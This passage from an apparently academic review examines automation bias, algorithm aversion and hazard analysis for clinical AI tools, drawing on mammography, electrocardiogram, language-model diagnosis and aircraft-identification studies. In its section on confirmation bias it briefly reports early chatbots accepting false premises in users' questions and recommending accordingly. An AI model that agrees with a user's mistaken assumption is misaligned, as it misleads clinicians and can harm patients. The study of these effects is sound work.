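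To learn how much reliance on the tool varies between people, a manufacturer needs to test more people, not just give each participant more images. If the tool causes every radiologist to overlook 5 per cent of the seeded cancers, at least one such error is almost certain to appear in 300 readings. But if one radiologist in 20 trusts the tool blindly and the others never do, a group of 15 has only a 54 per cent chance of including such a person, however many images each participant reads.

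### Watching reliance after release

Critics can object that even a large test doesn't show how people behave at work. Participants know that someone is watching, and FDA warns that they may be unrealistically careful. They also see far more errors than they would at work. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have a visible cancer and the tool misses one in ten of these, a radiologist sees a miss about once in 1,700 images. In the test plan, one group sees a miss once in every 10 images and the other once in every 50. Anyone who notices a few of these errors will start to check more carefully, so the test probably underestimates automation bias.

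Trust also grows over months, and a session of a few hours can't reproduce that. MedPro's *Artificial Intelligence Risks* cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at spotting polyps after getting used to an AI system that detects them.

Defenders of testing reply that observation should continue after release. ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to collect information from use, and NSF reports that the new AI supplement expects them to plan how often they will check for drift. Such plans usually concern the model. Radiologists' reliance can change while the model stays the same, so the manufacturer and the hospital would need to log it separately:

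- the version of the tool, and the marks and scores it showed
- the radiologist's own reading, if she recorded one before seeing the marks, and her final decision
- the time she spent on the image and the areas she enlarged
- how many images she read that hour and how long she has used the tool
- biopsy results and any cancer that doctors diagnose later

With these records, the hospital can calculate how many of the tool's misses the radiologist also overlooked and how many of its correct marks she dismissed. Counting how often she agrees with the tool is not enough, because agreement also rises when the tool improves. A drop in the time she spends on unmarked images gives an earlier warning, although practice may also make her faster.

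The most important figures take a long time to collect. On the assumptions above, a clinic that reads 50,000 images a year would expect the tool to miss about 30 cancers. Its radiologists would overlook 6 of these if they read as well as they do alone, and 12 if they relied on the absence of marks. The difference would probably be noticeable after a year, but some of the overlooked cancers would be discovered only later. A manufacturer that combines data from several hospitals could detect the difference sooner.

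In the meantime, the hospital could mix a few archived images with known cancers into the daily work and tell the radiologist about each one after she has read it. This would repeat the seeded test under real working conditions and, unlike Bye's "wild idea", would not give bad advice about an actual patient. The archived images take up reading time, and staff who know about them may be more alert than usual. The hospital also has to decide who may see the logs. Radiologists who expect managers to judge them by their time per image may leave images open longer, so the log would no longer measure attention.

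## The view that "bias" is the wrong thing to look for

A hospital can't tell from logged reading times whether a radiologist has grown complacent or just more skilled. Some human factors researchers think this is the wrong question. In their view, "complacency" and "automation bias" are mostly labels people give a decision once they know it ended badly. They want analysts to describe how people actually do the work and what makes it vary.

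### Judging a decision by its outcome

*Perspectives on Human Error* describes a case from 1947, when investigators blamed a series of military air accidents on the pilots. The investigators saw that the aircraft could fly, that other pilots flew them successfully, and that the instruments had shown the pilots what they needed to know. The pilots were the people closest to the accidents who could have acted differently, so they seemed to be the cause. Fitts and Jones then studied pilots in the cockpit and found that systematic problems in reading the instruments and operating the controls had produced the errors.

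An inquiry into the missed cancer could reason as the investigators did. Because the tumour was visible and other radiologists would have found it, the inquiry might blame the radiologist's automation bias. Analysts blamed the same bias after Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) explain why such conclusions are unreliable. Knowing the outcome distorts people's judgement of the decisions that led to it, and the outcome is only loosely related to how sound those decisions were. Suppose two radiologists each glance at an unmarked image for five seconds, and only one of the images shows a tumour. An inquiry would call the radiologist who missed the tumour complacent and would never examine the other, although both did the same thing.

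Woods and colleagues treat an error as a symptom and as the starting point for an investigation. They also hold that the same factors produce expertise and error. A radiologist who knows where to look can read scans quickly, but she may miss something elsewhere for the same reason. They doubt that biases found in college students doing artificial tasks explain much about disasters, particularly when the researchers have not studied those disasters in detail.

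Their book opens with a parable in which an operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some "enlightened people" blame the managers and designers instead, but the managers and designers answer that they didn't know what the consequences would be either. The enlightened people have no good reply. Hindsight can be as unfair to the designer of a screen as to the radiologist who uses it.

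A hazard analysis partly escapes this criticism because it is done before the accident. But analysts take many of their scenarios from accident reports. After an accident, a manufacturer could also cite the analysis's "automation bias" entry as proof that the user was the known weak point. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* warns that even the term "human error" can have unintended consequences for safety and justice.

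### Complacency as a folk model

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make a more basic objection. They use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one, and they find three faults in such models:

- They replace one label with another and do not break a broad idea into things that researchers can measure. "She missed the tumour because she was complacent" may say little more than that she didn't look carefully.
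- Nobody can prove them wrong. If the radiologist insists that she was paying attention, an investigator can answer that complacent people don't notice their complacency.
- People apply them too widely. A term from studies of pilots watching instruments may not fit someone who reads X-ray images one at a time.

Dekker and Hollnagel suggest that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance. For the radiologist, these could be the areas she enlarges and the share of the tool's misses that she also overlooks, both of which the hospital can log.

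The second fault depends on how carefully people define "complacency". If it means monitoring a system less than its reliability warrants, evidence can show that someone is not complacent, but only after somebody has worked out how much monitoring is warranted.

### How often an ideal monitor would check

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argue that a missed fault does not prove complacency. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, so even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To show complacency, a researcher must state how often an ideal monitor would check and then show that the person checked less often.

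A nurse who looks after an automatic infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein, can serve as an invented example. Let c be the cost of one check, T the number of hours between checks, f the number of failures per hour, and k the cost of each hour in which a failure goes unnoticed. If failures are rare and every check reveals them, a failure lasts half an interval on average before the nurse finds it. The average cost per hour is then:

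c/T + f × k × T/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/(f × k)). Suppose a check costs 1 unit, the pump fails once in 200 hours, and an hour of wrong dosing costs 100 units.

| Hours between checks | Cost of checking per hour | Expected cost of failures per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
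| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.13 |

The ideal nurse checks every two hours. If the pump fails just after a check, the patient receives the wrong dose for almost two hours, and an inquiry may well call the nurse complacent. With a pump that fails once in 800 hours, the best interval is four hours, so a nurse who checks half as often has adapted correctly. But if an hour of wrong dosing counts as 400 units of harm, the best interval is one hour, and a nurse who checks every two hours checks too rarely. People who disagree about whether she is complacent may disagree about how much weight to give the harm.

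*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to earlier data from a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks, one of them automated. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. The paper concludes that this does not fit the explanation that complacency caused their poor monitoring. The evidence is mixed, because their monitoring was still inefficient, and people could start with too much trust and then learn. The best strategy in this simulation was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the pump example, so researchers have to work out the standard separately for each task.

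The earlier figures for the screening tool allow a rough estimate of the extra reading time per additional cancer found. In the clinic with 50,000 images a year, relying on the absence of marks led to 6 more overlooked cancers. If careful reading takes 30 seconds longer per image, it adds about 417 hours a year, or 70 hours for each additional cancer found. Many services would consider that worthwhile. If the tool missed one cancer in 100 instead of one in ten, each additional cancer found would take about 700 hours, and the radiologists might find more cancers by spending that time on other work.

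### What could be wrong with relying on a good tool

If relying on the tool is the best policy overall, it is hard to call that reliance a bias on the one occasion when the tool is wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, defend the term against this objection. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which a user follows the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user follows the machine despite knowing of that evidence. They regard the weak form as negligence when the stakes are high.

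Their example of the strong form is a radiologist who sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a long history of smoking. Both are warning signs, but the software calls the nodule benign and he discharges the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues see two wrongs in this:

- The radiologist fails to govern his own actions, because he acts against his own judgement. A less confident user may not contradict herself in this way, but she has the same problem if repeated errors never lower her trust. Organisations can encourage this by demanding a lengthy justification whenever staff disagree with the software.
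- He fails in a duty to the patient. Hospitals keep a person in such decisions to weigh the reasons in each case, and the software's good record does not by itself justify sending this patient home.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at something they cannot check in a reasonable time. They also do not count evidence as accessible if an unreasonable workload keeps the user from it. Under their definition, an overworked radiologist may therefore not be biased, which concedes a good deal to the critics.

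Jovchevski and colleagues do not accept that low confidence in one's own judgement makes it rational to defer to an AI system. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates her as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with such incomes, but he follows its rating because the system is usually accurate. If the decision proves wrong, they would call it biased, because he had good reason to doubt the system in this case.

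The officer's knowledge makes this example convincing. His reasoning would be just as poor if the applicant later failed to repay another loan, so the outcome should not matter. Yet Jovchevski and colleagues also judge trust by whether the resulting decisions are correct, which brings back the problem of hindsight. In an experiment they cite, pathologists who replaced their own estimates with the AI's made 38 correct estimates wrong and improved 29 others. Only the 38 count as automation bias in their account, although the same habit may have produced all 67 changes.

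### FRAM: looking for dangerous combinations of normal work

Hollnagel, who now calls his own CREAM obsolete, developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to study work without first sorting it into correct actions and errors. FRAM is part of Safety-II, an approach that examines how work usually goes right. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, which are things people, machines or organisations do, and gives each function up to six aspects.

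| Aspect | Meaning | Example for the function "read the image" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The new image, with any marks |
| Output | What the function produces | An all-clear or a recall |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The woman's earlier images have arrived |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The radiologist's attention |
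| Control | What guides or limits it | The reading procedure |
| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | The images due by the end of the session |

The output of one function is often an aspect of another. For example, the archive outputs the earlier images, which are a precondition for reading. The analyst then asks the people who do the work how each output normally varies, for instance whether it comes late or is imprecise. Finally, the analyst looks for combinations in which ordinary variations reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance, and finds ways to damp them.

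In a hypothetical case at the screening clinic, a woman's earlier images arrive late from the archive, so the radiologist reads without them. The radiologist is behind schedule and moves quickly through images the tool hasn't marked. A software update has made the tool mark slightly fewer faint areas. The second radiologist is also behind and spends less time on images that her colleague has cleared. Each of these variations is common and usually harmless, and the faster reading lets the clinic finish its list, but together they lead both radiologists to miss a visible tumour.

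In the STPA table, giving the all-clear before the earlier images arrive was an unsafe control action in its own right. A FRAM analyst would treat it as a normal adjustment that becomes dangerous when combined with certain other conditions. One remedy would be to set new images aside until the earlier ones arrive, but only when the clinic is behind schedule.

FRAM relies heavily on the analyst's judgement. Ten functions that can each vary in three ways give 59,049 combinations, and the analyst has to choose which to examine. The method doesn't provide a probability for any of them.

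### Three analyses of an infusion pump

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* used FRAM, human reliability analysis and hazard analysis to study autonomous infusion pumps in intensive care. The university says the project focused on the clinical system more than on the technology. The researchers set out four scenarios with different levels of automation to explore what stakeholders thought about risk, handover and the investigation of adverse events.

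In one of the project's papers, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) call FRAM a "non-normative approach" and use it to explore why staff give infusions in different ways. In a hypothetical example, a FRAM analyst learns that nurses on a ward prepare the next syringe early on busy nights, and then asks which of the pump's functions depend on that timing.

Human reliability analysis suits a narrower task, such as taking over from the pump after an alarm, and hazard analysis suits working out which limits the pump's software needs to prevent an overdose. Without FRAM, the team might never learn about the syringes, but FRAM alone would give them no estimate of how often the takeover fails.

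### Bias as a prediction

Controlled experiments are less open to the charge of hindsight, because researchers decide in advance which answer is correct and can compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. It also reports that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The review proposes a mechanism in which attention plays the central part. Dekker and Hollnagel could reply that "attention" is also a broad term that needs breaking down.

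These findings support the critics on blame. If instructions don't prevent automation bias, carelessness is a poor explanation for it, and an analyst who knows this has a reason to change the design. The analyst can use the bias to predict, for example, that radiologists who see the tool's result first will overlook more of the cancers it missed than those who read the image first. A test could prove this prediction wrong, and the analyst can make it without blaming anyone. FRAM analysts need knowledge of these biases too, because they won't ask whether reading speeds up after months without a known miss unless someone suspects that it does.

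The objection still applies when an analyst uses a difference between groups to judge an individual. An experiment can show that wrong advice causes errors, but this doesn't show that users relied on the tool too much, which depends on how often the tool is right in daily work and how much effort checking takes. A hazard analysis entry that reads "radiologist becomes complacent" encourages the same kind of judgment. An entry that instead records her reading time and the number of images due per hour also directs investigators to whoever set that number.

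## Which biases have been measured and which hazards they point to

An analyst can use a bias to predict hazards only if it recurs in the next group of users, and the five views depend on different amounts of regularity. STPA requires only that a false belief is possible and that something in the design could produce it. A team using guide words has to know in which direction people tend to err, or nobody will suggest that error. Human reliability analysts also need the size of the effect, at least as a range, and it has to hold across workplaces. Usability engineers don't need a forecast, but they need people to behave in the test much as they do at work. Critics of the term "bias" expect local conditions to matter so much that an analyst can learn little about a particular clinic from a general tendency.

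Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, 121 of which reported favourable results for people working with AI. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as a success rate, because the studies measured different things and many took place in controlled settings. Only 57 studies measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports.

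Self-reports are a poor way to detect automation bias. In *Automation complacency*, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 randomised crossover study in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate overall. Nearly half of the errors the clinicians made with the AI were associated with misleading advice, but in interviews all of them denied that it had misled them.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

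The most direct way to measure automation bias is to give people advice that the researchers know is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues did this in a 2023 mammography experiment, in which the first ten suggestions were all correct and gave readers reason to trust the supposed AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of correct ratings was lower with a wrong suggestion than with a right one, by 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers, 57 among moderately experienced readers and 37 among very experienced readers.

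Physicians also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

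The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the group with errors in its advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These are averages over six cases, only three of which had errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, the difference in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of each group did.

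The trial had no group working without AI, which is an important gap because the 14-point difference may combine two effects. Physicians who received wrong advice lacked the help the other group had, and they may also have given up diagnoses they would have reached alone. Only the second effect is automation bias. The mammography experiment's comparison of right and wrong suggestions has the same weakness.

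Other studies suggest that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy well below the level people reached without AI. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots.

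### When a citation seems to support the answer

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by using a model's own errors. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, answers medical questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physicians first answered without CORA, then saw its answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

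Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. To find out how well they chose between their own answer and CORA's, Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which physicians switched to CORA's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and CORA was right.
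- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which physicians kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

Ideally, both scores would be 100 per cent. Someone who always follows the machine's advice would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it would score the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3 and 64.6 per cent, so they distinguished to some extent between good and bad advice. Chanda and colleagues point out that this is not the blind deference that the term "automation bias" suggests.

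The averages conceal a large difference, however.

| | No citation seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The same physicians also judged the citations, so the table doesn't prove that citations caused the change. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

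Trusting a supported answer was also generally reasonable. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93 per cent of the time when a majority thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 66 per cent of the time otherwise. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these and the physicians ended with the right answer in 141, so they would have done better in these cases by always accepting CORA's answer. An analyst who looked only at the 15 cases in which physicians gave up a right answer for a well-cited wrong one would miss that they relied on CORA too little overall.

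### Good advice that goes unused

Other trials also found that physicians gained less from a good system than they could have. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

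This could be algorithm aversion, but it could also be that the physicians had never learned how to question a language model. Newer trials are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one from 2025 in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In another, from 2026, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

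Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, set out to measure both biases in the same people. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

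Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure seems too high, because the analysis appears to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right and kept their answer would then count as averse. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets in five easier rounds would have produced about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. Half of the AI conditions gave correct advice, so 45 per cent of all trials means about 90 per cent of those with correct advice. That rate is hard to believe for cadets who had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, unless most of those counted as averse had simply agreed with the AI.

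The result on wrong advice doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show that military training protects people. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience with AI. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants in the condition without advice had no chance to revise their answer.

### What makes the effects stronger or weaker

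Experience helps people resist wrong AI output, but not reliably. The most experienced mammogram readers did better than the others when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they still rated fewer than half of those images correctly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. But Saadeh and colleagues hold that experts are no less prone to complacency, because it is partly learned carelessness. Both claims can be true if expertise helps people recognise errors when they check the output but doesn't make them more likely to check it.

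Experience with AI is different from experience in the task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest level of background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

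The curve fits the theory, but switching includes changes to the right answer as well as to the wrong one, so it is not the same as automation bias. Participants also identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source. The curve also does little to predict what an individual will do. Horowitz and Kahn's basic model for AI advice, which included task difficulty, practice scores, age, gender and education, explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in switching.

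Their results on confidence are easier to apply. People who failed every practice round switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent of the time for people with a perfect score. A new employee is therefore probably more likely to defer to the AI than a colleague who has just had a good week, even if both know equally little about AI.

Time pressure and workload generally increase reliance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance and accountability to other people reduced it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) similarly concludes from Parasuraman and Manzey's review that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which gave people less time or a worse view, switching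 after AI advice rose by about 3.5 points. Reliance also grows when an answer is hard to verify independently, as when a radiologist would have to order another scan.

A display of confidence can increase reliance, but not in every group. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested than when told that testing was still under way (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The comparable members of the public switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets' response was reasonable, since a well-tested system deserves more trust, but a misleading claim about testing would probably also have affected them more than the public.

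Explanations have mixed effects. In Strong and colleagues' review, 53 studies examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 found that they made the AI easier to interpret and improved accuracy, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance, so at least seven studies found both. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which deliberately biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

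The order of presentation matters for many designs, including the screening tool that hides its marks until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. The 2026 trial found benefits with either order, but *AI Consilium* does not report whether wrong advice did more harm when it came first.

More reliable systems tend to produce more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In one group of the trial in Pakistan, half of the cases contained an error, so the trial may understate the problem. Usability tests with many seeded errors can understate it for the same reason.

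### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

If people follow wrong advice equally often from a colleague and from a computer, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for an ordinary willingness to take advice. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets switched their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample, people switched most often for a human analyst with extensive testing and training. When the analyst and the AI were both in training, people switched more often for the AI.

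Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) reached a similar result in experiments on public-sector decisions. They compared algorithmic advice with the same advice from a human expert and found no automation bias in this sense. They did find selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns. In a later experiment, civil servants did not show this pattern.

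Wrong AI advice can still harm a patient even if the physician would have believed the same advice from a colleague. But these null results affect the choice of controls. If the adviser's identity matters little, labeling advice "generated by AI" will probably achieve little, and a wrong second opinion from a human could mislead the physician just as easily.

### From each bias to a hazard

The table connects the biases to hazards an analyst could examine. The first hazardous situation is based on the electrocardiogram study, and the rest are invented.

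| Bias | Evidence | What the AI does to trigger it | Hazardous situation | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (commission) | Several experiments in different tasks, with effects of very different size | It gives a definite wrong answer, perhaps with a citation that seems to support it | A patient without atrial fibrillation receives a prescription for blood thinners | Which wrong answers would look well supported on this screen? |
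| Automation bias (omission) | Older studies of automation; the newer trials mostly tested wrong advice and not missing warnings | It gives no alert | A patient leaves the pharmacy with two drugs that are dangerous together | What did staff check before they had the tool, and who checks it now? |
| Algorithm aversion | Physicians often reject correct advice, but the reasons are unclear | It raises many false alarms, or gives a correct answer with no visible support | A patient with blood poisoning stays on an ordinary ward after staff dismiss a correct alert | How could a user recognise correct advice that contradicts her? |
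| Anchoring | Wrong categories strongly affected mammogram ratings, but the experiment did not separate anchoring from automation bias | It shows a number or category before the user has formed an opinion | An emergency caller with a heart attack waits in the queue for minor cases | Does the user make an estimate before seeing the AI's? |
| Confirmation bias | Expected by specialists but not measured in these trials | It accepts a mistaken assumption in the user's question | A patient with a bloodstream infection goes home with tablets that cannot cure it | Does the system object when a request rests on a mistake? |
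| Selective adherence | Mixed, with a null result among civil servants | It gives advice that fits a stereotype | A family entitled to benefits loses them after a false fraud warning | Do staff override the advice equally often for different groups? |
| Anthropomorphism | No direct measurement in these trials | It apologises, reassures, or writes as if it understood | A person with symptoms of a stroke stays at home because a chatbot sounded sure | What does the user believe the system has understood? |

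The row on confirmation bias is based on Schwartz and colleagues' expectation that clinicians will seldom challenge advice they wanted to hear. They also describe a related fault in early chatbots, which tended to accept false statements in users' questions. If a physician asks which tablets to prescribe without asking whether tablets are suitable, such a chatbot could recommend some even when they are not. The user's bias and the model's tendency to agree reinforce each other, so the analyst has to consider them together.

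Anthropomorphism could plausibly create a hazard, but there is little evidence that it does. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that fluent explanations make a language model's output more credible, and *Augmentation or erosion?* says that such language could plausibly worsen automation bias but that this is untested. An analyst can list the hazard but has no basis for estimating its frequency, though later research on chatbots and agents may provide one.

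The third column, what the AI does, is the easiest to overlook because an analyst may think of a bias as something users bring with them. A team can test for many of the AI behaviors that trigger biases without involving users. For example, it can count how often the system cites a source that appears to support a wrong answer, or how many of a hundred questions with false assumptions the system objects to.

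### Opposite biases in the same group

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians both over-relied and under-relied on the same system within one session. The controls in the table are invented, but designers of such products could easily propose them.

| What goes wrong | Control that would help | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: physicians give up a right answer when a citation seems to support CORA's wrong one (15 of 23 cases) | They must write a reason before changing their answer | They correct fewer of their own mistakes |
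| Under-reliance: physicians keep a wrong answer when no citation seems to support CORA's right one (33 of 50 cases) | They must write a reason before rejecting CORA's answer | They give up more of their right answers |

A product can't sensibly have both rules, because physicians would then have to justify every disagreement, whichever way they resolved it. An analyst who wrote a separate entry for each bias could still recommend both, because each would look correct on its own.

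Analysts can use these figures to choose between the rules. If the first rule made physicians 10 percentage points less likely to accept CORA's answer, whether right or wrong, it would save about 5 right answers in the 48 cases where only the physician was right. It would also prevent about 17 corrections in the 171 cases where only CORA was right. The rule would therefore be worthwhile only if giving up a right answer did more than 3.6 times as much harm as keeping a wrong one (171 divided by 48). This could be true if, for instance, giving up a right answer usually led to a dangerous drug and keeping a wrong one usually led to a short delay.

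With a less accurate system, the same rule could prevent more errors than it causes. CORA's questions came from existing medical tests, which the underlying model may have seen in training. When Chanda and colleagues tried CORA with Llama 4 on open-ended questions about newer case reports, it answered 62 per cent correctly. The two sets of questions are not directly comparable, but physicians would benefit from resisting CORA more if it were right in fewer than half of its disagreements with them.

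Reducing one bias doesn't necessarily increase the other. Kahn and colleagues make this point, although their measure of aversion is too doubtful to prove it. A control that makes people generally more or less trusting exchanges one error for another, but one that helps them recognise which answers are wrong can reduce both. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a gain of 7.6 points in a trial that showed physicians an accuracy rating for each case, which suggests that this is possible.

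### What to assume and what to measure

An analyst can safely assume before release that some competent users will accept wrong advice, including experienced users and those with training in AI. The effect has appeared with mammograms, electrocardiograms, written cases and aircraft. The analyst can also reasonably expect it to happen more often when people are in a hurry or can't easily check the answer, and that many won't notice it in themselves. An analyst should assume that users will reject some correct advice too, even though the cause is often unclear. These assumptions are enough for STPA and guide words, which analysts use to identify what could go wrong and in which direction.

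Chanda and colleagues' data show how often physicians who were right at first went along with CORA's error, which gives a direct estimate of THERP's weight *a* for dependence. The weight is 17 out of 48, or 35 per cent, which lies between THERP's values for moderate and high dependence. But it is 8 per cent when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer and 65 per cent when one did. If the weight can vary this much within one product and one group of physicians, a hospital can't use the value from someone else's study.

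The manufacturer therefore has to measure how often its users accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, using the finished screen and a realistic workload. It also has to test the effects of showing the advice earlier or later and of any explanation or confidence score, because the published results are inconsistent. To detect selective adherence, it has to compare decisions about different groups of people, since an overall average could hide the problem. The critics of "bias" are right that local conditions strongly affect these numbers, but the direction of the error is regular enough for a manufacturer to know what to test.

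## Whether the methods find these hazards

Knowing that users tend to accept wrong advice only helps if the analysts write the resulting hazard down. Each of the methods described so far has produced plausible hazards, but a competent team with no method at all would have thought of some of them too. Three kinds of evidence could show that a method is worth the time it takes:

- **Agreement.** Different analysts who apply the method to the same system find largely the same hazards.
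- **Prediction.** The errors that analysts predict later occur, and few others do.
- **Comparison.** Analysts find more with the method than with another method, or with none, on the same system.

Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, analysts who only ask whether a device has a power cord will agree with each other, but they will learn nothing about the user's judgement.

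### Agreement between analysts

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: one that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature infants, one that adjusts insulin doses, and one that generates images from text. For the sepsis system, they describe a hazard that an audit of the model alone would miss. Even if the model is acceptably accurate, a clinician may misdiagnose an infant because she trusts an alert too much or misreads it.

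One author led all three analyses and then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's views and that a careless analyst can leave people out of the diagram. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists, but they don't report how closely such lists agree.

In an invented example, two analysts study the breast-screening tool separately. One finds 20 hazardous scenarios and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Comparing the lists shows that the analysts share only 40 per cent of the 25 scenarios they found between them. The second analyst found half of the first one's scenarios, so she probably found about half of all there are. That puts the total at about 30 (20 × 15 / 10), with about five on neither list. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how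 many fish live in a lake.

The estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. Two engineers who have never watched a radiologist at work might both leave out automation bias. Their lists would then overlap more, and the estimate of what they had missed would be too low. Close agreement can therefore mean that the analysts missed the same hazards. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes) for the same system, and considers this disagreement legitimate.

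### Predictions and what happened later

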